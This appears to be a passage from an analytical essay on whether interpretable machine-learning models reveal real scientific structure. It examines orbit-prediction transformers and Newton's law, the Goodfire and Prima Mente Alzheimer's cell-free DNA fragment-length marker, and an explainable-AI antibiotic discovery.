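| Transformer, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) |
| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |
| Oracle, all five samples | m1·m2/r² |

Only two of the transformer's five formulas contain the distance. The formula for the second sample is practically constant, because a simulated planet has at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so 2.19·m1 is close to zero.

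Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. But each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, so there is no reason to expect a different law in each. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions well, and the search returns a different bad fit each time. That is still evidence against the transformer having learned Newton's law.

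The comparison with the oracle is less fair than it looks. The oracle averaged the true forces in the two most similar labelled cases rather than discovering the law, and the team had chosen test cases that were close to labelled ones. Its success shows that the search can find Newton's formula in accurate predictions. The oracle also received the planet's mass directly. In the simulation, planets don't pull on one another and their star barely moves, so a planet's mass has practically no effect on the positions, and the force can't be calculated from them alone. However, the team supplied two labelled forces for each test system, from which the transformer could in principle have inferred what it was missing.

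Another experiment partly answers this objection. The team trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, so that both masses affected the positions. This model did about as badly on the probe, and the search returned m1/e^r, which is also wrong.

### Newton's formula from a network built on Newton's laws

A network with a different design had already led to the right formula. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used NASA data giving the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and checked it on the last three.

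They built much of classical mechanics into the network:

- One small network calculates an interaction for every pair of bodies from their relative position.
- The interaction on one body is equal and opposite to the interaction on the other, as Newton's third law requires.
- Each body has one adjustable number. Its acceleration is the sum of its interactions divided by that number, as in Newton's second law, so the number plays the role of mass.
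- Training rotates the whole system at random, which discourages the network from favouring any direction in space.

Symbolic regression on the pairwise interaction then recovered Newton's formula, including a gravitational constant close to the true one. The formula predicted the last three years better than the network it came from. When the team replaced the small network with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

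Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have recovered the formula without Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They also say that their choice of coordinates helped, and it probably helped a lot. The network worked with the logarithms of masses and distances, and produced the force's strength through an exponential. In logarithms, Newton's law is

log F = log G + log m1 + log m2 − 2·log r

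which is a straight-line relationship, the easiest kind for a network to learn.

The data were planetary positions that NASA calculates by fitting equations of motion, which already include gravity, to astronomical measurements. Using these positions as data is only partly circular, because a badly wrong law would not have fitted the measurements.

The match is therefore evidence about what the team left open, especially the exponent of −2, and not about the second and third laws, which no result could have contradicted. A network of this design could have learned a force that falls with the cube of the distance, which would have given the formula a different exponent. The masses are a further check, because the team fixed only the Sun's and the network inferred the rest. The estimates were worst for bodies with little pull on their neighbours, such as Venus, which has no moons. Newtonian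 physics predicts this pattern, because a body's mass can be inferred only from how it moves other bodies.

### Transformers that learn ellipses or forces

Two replies to Vafa and colleagues appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers differently and found signs of Newtonian structure. They first examined Vafa's published transformer, which represents each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and starts training with no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, its embeddings reflected the true coordinates only roughly (R² of about 0.86). Liu and colleagues argue that a model without a good map of space can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

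They made three changes and tested them on a simpler simulation with one planet and a Sun of fixed mass. First, they used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead of tokens. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away, so their second change was to add noise to the positions during training, which taught the transformer to correct such errors. Third, they varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the transformer can use.

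Context length matters because Newton's laws require only two recent positions. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

With a hundred positions, a model could instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it. The team tested which description better matched each transformer using linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity.

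| Context length | Force recovered (R²) | Shape of the ellipse recovered (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the short-context transformer Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian model predicted future positions more accurately, so an analyst choosing by accuracy would have kept the account based on ellipses. As with underspecification, good predictions on the training task did not determine which account a model would fit, but here the difference came from a deliberate choice of context length rather than a random seed.

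The result shows that a fairly general transformer can represent forces, but not that one would learn to do so without guidance, because the team chose a context of two positions knowing that Newton's equations need only two. They acknowledge that their probes require knowing what to look for. The probes also show only that a quantity can be read from the transformer, not that the transformer uses it, and each transformer contained a fair amount of information about the quantities associated with the other.

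Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the test rather than the training, arguing that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, left the transformer unchanged, and trained a linear probe to read the force from one of its later layers. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for a fine-tuned transformer. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the transformer's layers had made the force easier to read. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most carried less information about speed and distance.

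Part of the gap may come from the data, though. The star's mass was always 1 in the fine-tuning examples, while the linear probe apparently learned from systems with many different masses. In our own solar system, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its estimates of the force on Uranus were off by about 70%.

Internò and colleagues also claim that symbolic regression on the probe's output recovered the inverse-square law. Their best formula was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. The part they call recovered physics, 0.1/r², includes neither mass. They label the sine "residual noise", but a sine can be as large as 1, while 0.1/r² is below 0.1 at any distance greater than 1. In a simpler candidate formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. Someone who did not already know Newton's law would have had little reason to keep the 0.1/r² term and dismiss the sine.

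Vafa's result and the linear probe's can both be right, because a model may contain information about force that a probe can read and still not use it when learning something new.

### Why a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough

In the orbit experiments, everyone knew the right answer. Scientists who train a model on a disease or a climate record usually don't. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask what such a scientist may conclude from a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it. They write the situation as a chain:

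phenomenon ← model ← explanation

Each arrow means "approximates". A reliability check compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Neither takes the phenomenon's structure, meaning its causes and mechanisms, as an input. Oh and Jin conclude that the two checks together can't justify a claim about that structure, however good the results.

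They defend this with three cases. The easiest is the COVID-19 networks that used text markers on X-rays, because they failed at new hospitals. In the second, hypothetical case, sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital that anyone can test. A model that detects position and a model that detects disease would make identical predictions, so adding hospitals would not help. A sick patient lying in the healthy patients' position would distinguish the two models, but someone would have to arrange that test, which requires knowing what to vary.

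The last case has no misleading cue. Two models agree with the world on every possible input and pass both checks, but only one works as the world does. A scientist who happens to have the right model believes something true about the world, but has no better evidence for it than a colleague who has the wrong model and believes something false. Oh and Jin say that the first scientist is merely lucky.

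Lemos and colleagues built physics into their network, which could be seen as avoiding this problem. Oh and Jin answer that any structure secured this way came from the network's designer, and that a constraint fixes a model only at a certain level of detail and leaves it free below that. Their answer fairly describes the second and third laws in Lemos's network. The exponent of −2 is a mixed case, since the design made it easy to find but the data determined its value. Data and outside assumptions can together support a conclusion that neither would support alone, which is consistent with Oh and Jin's argument.

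### Whether success makes shared structure likely

A more serious challenge is that a model is unlikely to keep predicting accurately unless it has something in common with the world. Oh and Jin show that a model can predict perfectly with the wrong structure, but not that such models are common. If they are rare, accurate prediction is good evidence that a model's structure is right, though not proof.

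Some evidence supports this view. IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on oscillators that internally computes the matrix exponential, which a physicist would use for the same problem. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) points out that later theories of the planets preserved parts of earlier ones. Ptolemy's circles are ellipses with no elongation, and Einstein's mechanics reduces to Newton's at low speeds. But Ptolemy tracked planetary positions even though he put the Earth at the centre. The geometry of the orbits carried over from one theory to the next, while ideas about what produces them changed sharply.

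The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a passed test supports the claim that a model shares the world's structure. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that shares this structure has a 90% chance of passing a new kind of test, and one that doesn't has a 30% chance. Each pass then triples the odds that the model shares the structure. Four independent passes multiply the odds by 81, which raises a probability of 10% to 90%.

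But accurately predicting a single planet's orbit doesn't change the odds that a model uses forces rather than ellipses, because both methods work. Ziming Liu, the lead author of the first reply, writes in a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, that when a model has only one task, many different "world models" may do equally well. He suggests training on more varied tasks, such as predicting chaotic motion, where fitting ellipses fails but Newton's laws still apply.

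Convergent success can therefore make shared structure likely if the tests include situations where the rival accounts disagree. Finding those situations takes knowledge about the world that neither the model's accuracy nor its explanation supplies, so Oh and Jin are right about the two checks on their own. Even then, no test could decide between rivals that agree in every testable situation, such as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics.

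### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Oh and Jin accept a more modest use of explanations, based on a distinction they take from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. A how-possibly explanation describes how something could come about, as in "An inverse-square pull would produce elliptical planetary orbits." A how-actually explanation identifies how it does come about, as in "The Sun's gravity keeps the planets in their orbits."

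Sullivan calls the gap between a model and the thing it represents "link uncertainty". Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a how-possibly explanation becomes a how-actually one when scientific evidence, such as evidence from new patients or experiments, reduces this uncertainty. Scientists don't need to understand every detail of the model first. In the later paper, Oh and Jin add that even a how-possibly explanation needs some outside support, such as an existing theory or a feasible test. Otherwise it may only describe a quirk of the training data.

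Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue by Klein and colleagues. Their best model for recognising type 2 diabetes focused on nerve structures and two less-studied types of hormone-producing cell, rather than on the beta cells that make insulin. The explanations also led the team to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. The islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, even after the team accounted for age, sex and body mass index. That measurement is evidence about the tissue itself and does not depend on how the model works. The team proposed that chemical signals from nearby fat cells affect the islets, but this is still a how-possibly explanation. Testing it would require changing those signals and observing the effect on the islets.

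## An Alzheimer's blood marker and an antibiotic class found through explanations

In the pancreas study, an explanation led researchers to measure something in the tissue itself. Another team used an explanation to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in new patients' blood, and a third used one to choose chemicals that might kill bacteria.

The Alzheimer's finding concerns cell-free DNA, the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. The fragments carry chemical tags called methyl groups, which help control which genes are active. The pattern of tags, called methylation, differs between cell types. Fragments also differ in length, measured in base pairs, the units of the DNA code. In a living cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, with about 147 base pairs around each spool and about 20 more leading to the next. Enzymes tend to cut the DNA between spools,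 so a typical fragment is about 167 base pairs long.

In *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) introduced Pleiades, a family of models trained on human DNA sequences with the methylation marked. Prima Mente, the neuroscience company that developed Pleiades, added a classifier that combines the models' representations of a person's DNA fragments to predict whether that person has Alzheimer's. Its training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The patients and healthy controls were similar in age and sex.

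The interpretability company Goodfire then worked with Prima Mente to find out what the classifier relied on. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire's research post from January 2026, reports that the classifier relied mainly on fragment length. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, and the team had expected methylation to matter most.

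### From a model to eleven measurements

The team went from the model to a simple blood test in five steps:

1. They trained probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes could read a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but were less good at identifying which part of the genome it came from.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to find the features that most affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
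3. They chose seven measurements of length, such as the average and the share of fragments in certain size ranges, and calculated each one for 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidates.
4. They resampled the 81 people 100 times, selected useful measurements each time, and kept the 11 that came up in at least 90 resamples.
5. They fitted a logistic regression to those 11 and tested it on 25 people from a different study, OPTIMA.

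The resampling in step 4 reuses the same 81 people, so a measurement that happens to separate these patients from these controls will probably pass in most resamples. With 2,478 candidates, some are likely to pass by luck. Good performance on these 81 people is therefore weak evidence, and the OPTIMA result is the one that matters.

Goodfire reports that result as an AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. For example, if 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the patient scored higher in about 122 of them.

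| Measurements used | People tested | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | OPTIMA | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | OPTIMA | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | OPTIMA | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | OPTIMA | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Final classifier | Parkinson's dataset | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so the classifier probably did better than guessing. With the split of 12 and 13, a classifier that guessed would reach 0.78 only about once in 100 tries.

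Goodfire also claims that fragment length "generalizes better than the biomarker classes previously reported", but the evidence for this is weaker. The interval for methylation reaches 0.79, so methylation could be as good as fragment length appears to be. If the two results were independent, a gap as large as 0.23 would arise by chance about 16% of the time. But both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so comparing their scores person by person might give a clearer answer, and Goodfire reports only the separate intervals. The methylation classifier also used simple summaries, such as the average methylation in each region, and other ways of using methylation might work better.

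### Interpretations added after the result

The post supports the finding with several observations about biology that the team did not test in a similar way. For one of them, the team plotted Pleiades' internal representations of many fragments in three dimensions, and fragments of increasing length formed a U-shaped curve. The team looked for lengths where the curvature was unusual and found several. Some matched lengths that biologists already considered important, most notably 167 base pairs.

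That match is weak evidence. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* reports that about 167 base pairs is the most common fragment length in blood plasma. A model trained on these fragments might represent that length differently from others even if length has nothing to do with Alzheimer's. There are also many other peaks to match, since smaller ones occur about every 10 base pairs below 150, so any length in that range is within about 5 base pairs of a peak.

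The post is also inconsistent about what the team found at 167. Its results section reports a minimum in curvature there, while its discussion describes peaks at 147 and 167. One of these is presumably a slip. But the post interprets both to mean that Pleiades devotes extra capacity to biologically meaningful lengths, so the interpretation evidently did not depend on whether the curve had a minimum or a peak at 167.

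The informative regions also lie near genes "plausibly related to AD", including some known risk genes. But the team chose all 354 regions because their methylation differs in cell types relevant to Alzheimer's, so many of them may lie near such genes. A fairer test would be to give a geneticist several lists of genes, one from the informative regions and the others from regions drawn at random from the 354, and ask which list looks most relevant.

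Goodfire also notes that the 11 measurements came from all four cell types it studied, and suggests that both brain and immune cells are involved. If each type supplied a quarter of the candidates, 11 random picks would include all four types 83% of the time.

Goodfire says further work must confirm whether the regions regulate the genes and whether they have any causal role in the disease. These observations are all consistent with the finding, but they add little to the result from the 25 people, because the team would probably have found something similar even if fragment length had no connection with Alzheimer's.

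### How handling changes blood samples

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might predict Alzheimer's because of a confounder, something that differs between patients and controls but is not part of the disease. One candidate is the way clinics and laboratories handle blood. While a sample waits in its tube, white blood cells die and release DNA, much of it in long pieces. *Evaluation of automatic cell free DNA extraction metrics* reports that in tubes containing EDTA, a common anticoagulant, the average ratio of long to short DNA rose from 0.02 at the start to 0.11 after 48 hours and 0.13 after a week. Among tubes designed to stabilise the cells, one brand showed no contamination from white blood cells and another only a small increase, but a third had an even higher ratio than the EDTA tubes after a week.

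Equipment and storage also affect measurements of plasma DNA. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* found that fragment size varied significantly between seven extraction kits. It also found, in 219 clinical samples, that fragments were shorter when the laboratory had processed the blood immediately than when the plasma came from an archive. *Adapting Clinical Chemistry Plasma as a Source for Liquid Biopsies* reports slightly more short fragments in plasma from one type of heparin tube than in plasma from EDTA tubes. *Impact of Long-Term Plasma Storage on Cell-Free DNA Epigenetic Biomarker Studies* links longer storage to more contamination with DNA from intact cells in 1,070 samples.

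Researchers in the field know about these effects. In a review that Goodfire cites, *The Potential of cfDNA as Biomarker*, Aydın, Özdemir and Adıgüzel (2025) consider EDTA tubes sufficient if the laboratory processes the blood within four to six hours. In *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report the tube type, the processing time and how they spun the samples.

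A difference in blood handling between the Oxford study and OPTIMA would not by itself produce the 0.78, because that figure compares patients with controls within OPTIMA. The confounder would have to separate patients from controls in the same direction in both studies. This could happen if, for instance, patients gave blood at clinics that sent it elsewhere for processing, while healthy volunteers gave theirs next to the laboratory. Both studies took place in Oxford (OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing), where researchers may have handled blood in similar ways. A cohort from another country would have been a stronger test.

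As a precaution, Goodfire ranked the regions within each person for each measurement and used the ranks instead of the lengths. The ranks would not change if a delay lengthened the fragments in every region by the same amount, but a delay may not affect every region equally. Berman, Erdman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels*, explain that many of the places where DNA breaks depend on how each type of cell arranges its nucleosomes. Extra DNA from white blood cells could therefore change the lengths more in some regions than in others.

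Berman and colleagues' main results give the finding some support. They sequenced DNA from the blood of cancer patients and traced an excess of fragments between 1,000 and 4,000 base pairs to delays in processing, but concluded that an excess of fragments shorter than 145 base pairs was not an artefact. An unusually large number of Goodfire's 11 measurements concern fragments in about the same size range as these shorter ones, below the length of the nucleosome core.

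In the cancer patients, however, the samples with many short fragments had more DNA from both blood cells and tumours. Berman and colleagues suspect that inflammation or another body-wide response is the cause. If people with Alzheimer's have a similar response, fragment length could be a real biological sign without being specific to the disease.

The classifier's AUROC of 0.51 on the Parkinson's dataset does little to rule out a blood-handling problem. Goodfire takes it as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's rather than neurodegeneration in general, which is reasonable if the samples were comparable. But a classifier that had learned a quirk in how the Alzheimer's studies handled blood would also score about 0.5 on a Parkinson's dataset without that quirk.

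Other illnesses would make useful comparisons. Cui, Du and colleagues had already studied fragment lengths in 48 people with a recent stroke and 20 healthy people (*The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, 2020). Running the Alzheimer's classifier on data like these would show whether it also responds to damaged blood vessels in the brain.

A laboratory could test the effect of delay directly with blood from healthy volunteers. It would split each sample, process one half immediately and the other the next day, and run both through the classifier. If the halves got similar scores, a delay of that length could not explain the result. Zhang and colleagues used the same logic when they tested whether networks trained only to detect contrast could separate COVID-19 patients from others.

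### Surprise as evidence

The team expected methylation but found fragment length. This makes the finding more credible in one respect, since nobody could have selected fragment length for its familiarity. The same was true of LINC00486 in the HIV study.

But surprising findings are less likely to be true to begin with, and mistakes in the data often produce surprises. The pneumonia model's asthma rule was surprising because it reflected how hospitals treated patients. A difference in how laboratories handled blood could produce an equally surprising finding.

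An example with invented figures shows how much the OPTIMA test helps. Suppose that before the test, fragment length has a 5% probability of reflecting the biology of Alzheimer's, a 5% probability of reflecting a confounder present in both studies, and a 90% probability of being a chance pattern among the 81 people. A real marker and a shared confounder would each have a 50% probability of reaching an AUROC of 0.78 in OPTIMA, while a chance pattern would have a 1% probability.

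| Account of the fragment-length signal | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology of Alzheimer's | 5% | 42% |
| Confounder in both studies | 5% | 42% |
| Chance pattern | 90% | 15% |

On these figures, the test makes biology much more likely, mostly by making chance much less likely. It does not help to choose between biology and the confounder, which were equally likely before the test and remain so.

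Pleiades could also be expected to represent length, because it learns to predict DNA fragments one unit at a time, and tracking its position in a fragment could help it do so. Even an untrained network might contain information about length, so comparing Pleiades with a randomised version would help to interpret the probes. It was still surprising that the nine features most important to the diagnosis all tracked length. But cancer research had already linked short fragments to disease, and the team drew on that research when it chose the seven measurements.

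### Waiting for a larger test

Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way. With about 400 people instead of 25, and the same AUROC, the interval for fragment length would narrow to roughly 0.73 to 0.83. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for customers, says that the markers are undergoing experimental validation and promises a publication. It describes what the results would mean for patients "if validated", but lists the identification of the new markers as an outcome already achieved.

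Outside coverage has mostly repeated the finding without examining it. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* summarised the post without mentioning how few people were in the test or how sample handling might affect the result. The biotechnology magazine GEN made a stronger claim than Goodfire did, writing that Pleiades had "demonstrated" that fragmentation patterns can act as a new class of markers. It also reported that Prima Mente is running Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the UK. Such a study could provide the new patients needed to test the finding, but a good result for the full model would not by itself validate the 11 measurements.

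Pleiades also appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, in *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*. The paper's abstract covers gene regulation and several cell-free DNA tasks but does not mention Alzheimer's.

A fragment-length test would also have to add something to the blood tests doctors already have. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis Into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in which both specialists and primary care doctors diagnosed patients with about 90% accuracy after seeing the results of one such test.

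### An antibiotic chosen with the help of explanations

A chemical is easier to test than a blood marker, because a researcher can add it to bacteria and see whether they stop growing. Felix Wong and colleagues did this in an antibiotic study that *Nature* published online in December 2023. Wong and Collins (2023), in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, summarise the work, which went like this:

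1. The team tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory. They recorded whether each one stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether it killed three types of human cell.
2. They trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict both results. They then applied the networks to 12,076,365 compounds.
3. They kept the compounds with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, an unusual structure and suitable properties for a drug. This left 3,646.
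4. For 380 of these, they looked for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that accounts for much of its predicted antibiotic activity. The search repeatedly deletes atoms and bonds and uses the network to score what remains.
5. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and concentrated on a rationale shared by two promising ones, compounds 1 and 2.

Both compounds worked against bacteria that resist several drugs, including MRSA, a hard-to-treat form of *S. aureus*. Compound 1 also reduced MRSA levels in two kinds of experiments on infected mice, which is strong evidence that it can fight the bacteria in a living animal. This evidence does not depend on whether people find the rationale convincing or whether the network is right about other compounds.

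It is harder to tell how much the explanations contributed. Wong and Collins write that the laboratory tests showed their approach "substantially increases true discovery rates", but the approach includes the networks' predictions and the chemical filters as well as the rationales. Lynn Silver, an outside expert quoted alongside the summary, says the system "may well improve the odds" compared with random screening. A network without explanations could also beat random screening, probably by a wide margin.

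The study reports that active compounds were more common in the structural classes that the rationales identified. This is closer to the right comparison, but if the compounds outside those classes had lower predicted activity, the predictions alone could explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the explanations, a team would take compounds with equally high scores, choose half by their rationales and half at random, and compare how many in each half killed bacteria.

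The same laboratory had used graph neural networks to find halicin, another compound that stops bacteria from growing, before it developed the method for extracting rationales. Finding a new antibiotic therefore doesn't show that a team needed to understand its model.

The rationales may still have been useful for finding a class of antibiotics rather than a single one. If chemists know which part of a molecule matters, they can look for other molecules that contain it and change the rest to make a better drug. The team had filtered out familiar structures before looking, so the unfamiliar structure of compounds 1 and 2 is not a surprise in the sense discussed above.

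The explanations did not reveal how the compounds work. Wong and Collins describe their models as "mechanism agnostic", meaning the models predict whether a compound kills bacteria but not how. The team learned from further experiments that compounds 1 and 2 disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

The published tests of compound 1 go no further than mice, and most candidate drugs fail later. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, estimate that around 90% fail in preclinical work or the first phase of human trials. According to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, only 29 new antibiotics have received marketing authorisation since 2010. Wong's team has since published a protocol for other laboratories, which should make it easier to test whether rationales help with other bacteria and diseases.

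### New patients, new compounds and interventions

Both teams tested their findings on new cases, but the antibiotic team also ran experiments. They added the compounds to dishes of bacteria and gave compound 1 to infected mice, so they could compare results with and without treatment. The Alzheimer's team could only observe people who already had the disease or didn't, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

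| | Alzheimer's marker | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 25 people from a second Oxford study | 283 compounds tested in the laboratory |
| Intervention | None | Compounds added to bacteria, compound 1 given to mice |
| Best-supported claim | Fragment length differs between patients and controls | Compound 1 reduces MRSA in mice |
| Main open question | Whether the disease causes the difference | Whether the rationales improved the search |

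A blood test can be useful without measuring a cause of the disease. If Alzheimer's led to inflammation that shortened DNA fragments, doctors might still use fragment length to help diagnose it. They couldn't if the difference in length came from delays at one city's laboratories, because it would disappear elsewhere. So for a diagnostic test, larger groups of patients from several countries would be more useful than a full account of the mechanism.

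Experimental success is also limited evidence about how the model works. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, a review article, takes the antibiotic results to demonstrate that deep-learning models "are explainable and functional". The experiments support "functional", but compound 1 would have cured the same mice even if the rationale had been wrong about why the network gave it a high score.

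The rationale search provides separate evidence about the network, because the network itself scores each part of a molecule. But a piece of a molecule is an unusual input, and the network might score it highly for reasons that don't apply to the whole molecule. To find out whether the highlighted part is what kills bacteria, chemists would have to make one set of molecules that keep that part and differ elsewhere, and another set in which only that part changes.

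In the Alzheimer's study, the team explained Pleiades, but the successful classifier was a new logistic regression with 11 inputs. It could work well on new patients whether or not Pleiades used fragment length. Its success makes the explanation of Pleiades somewhat more likely to be correct, since an accurate model is more likely to use length if length predicts the disease. But the two models could be about equally accurate and still disagree about individual patients, as Bensmail's tumour models did.

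Goodfire says it also removed the main signals from Pleiades to study weaker ones they had masked. A more direct test of the explanation would be to change the lengths of the fragments given to Pleiades while keeping their methylation as similar as possible. If the explanation is right, this should change the predicted diagnosis more than altering the methylation while keeping the lengths the same does.
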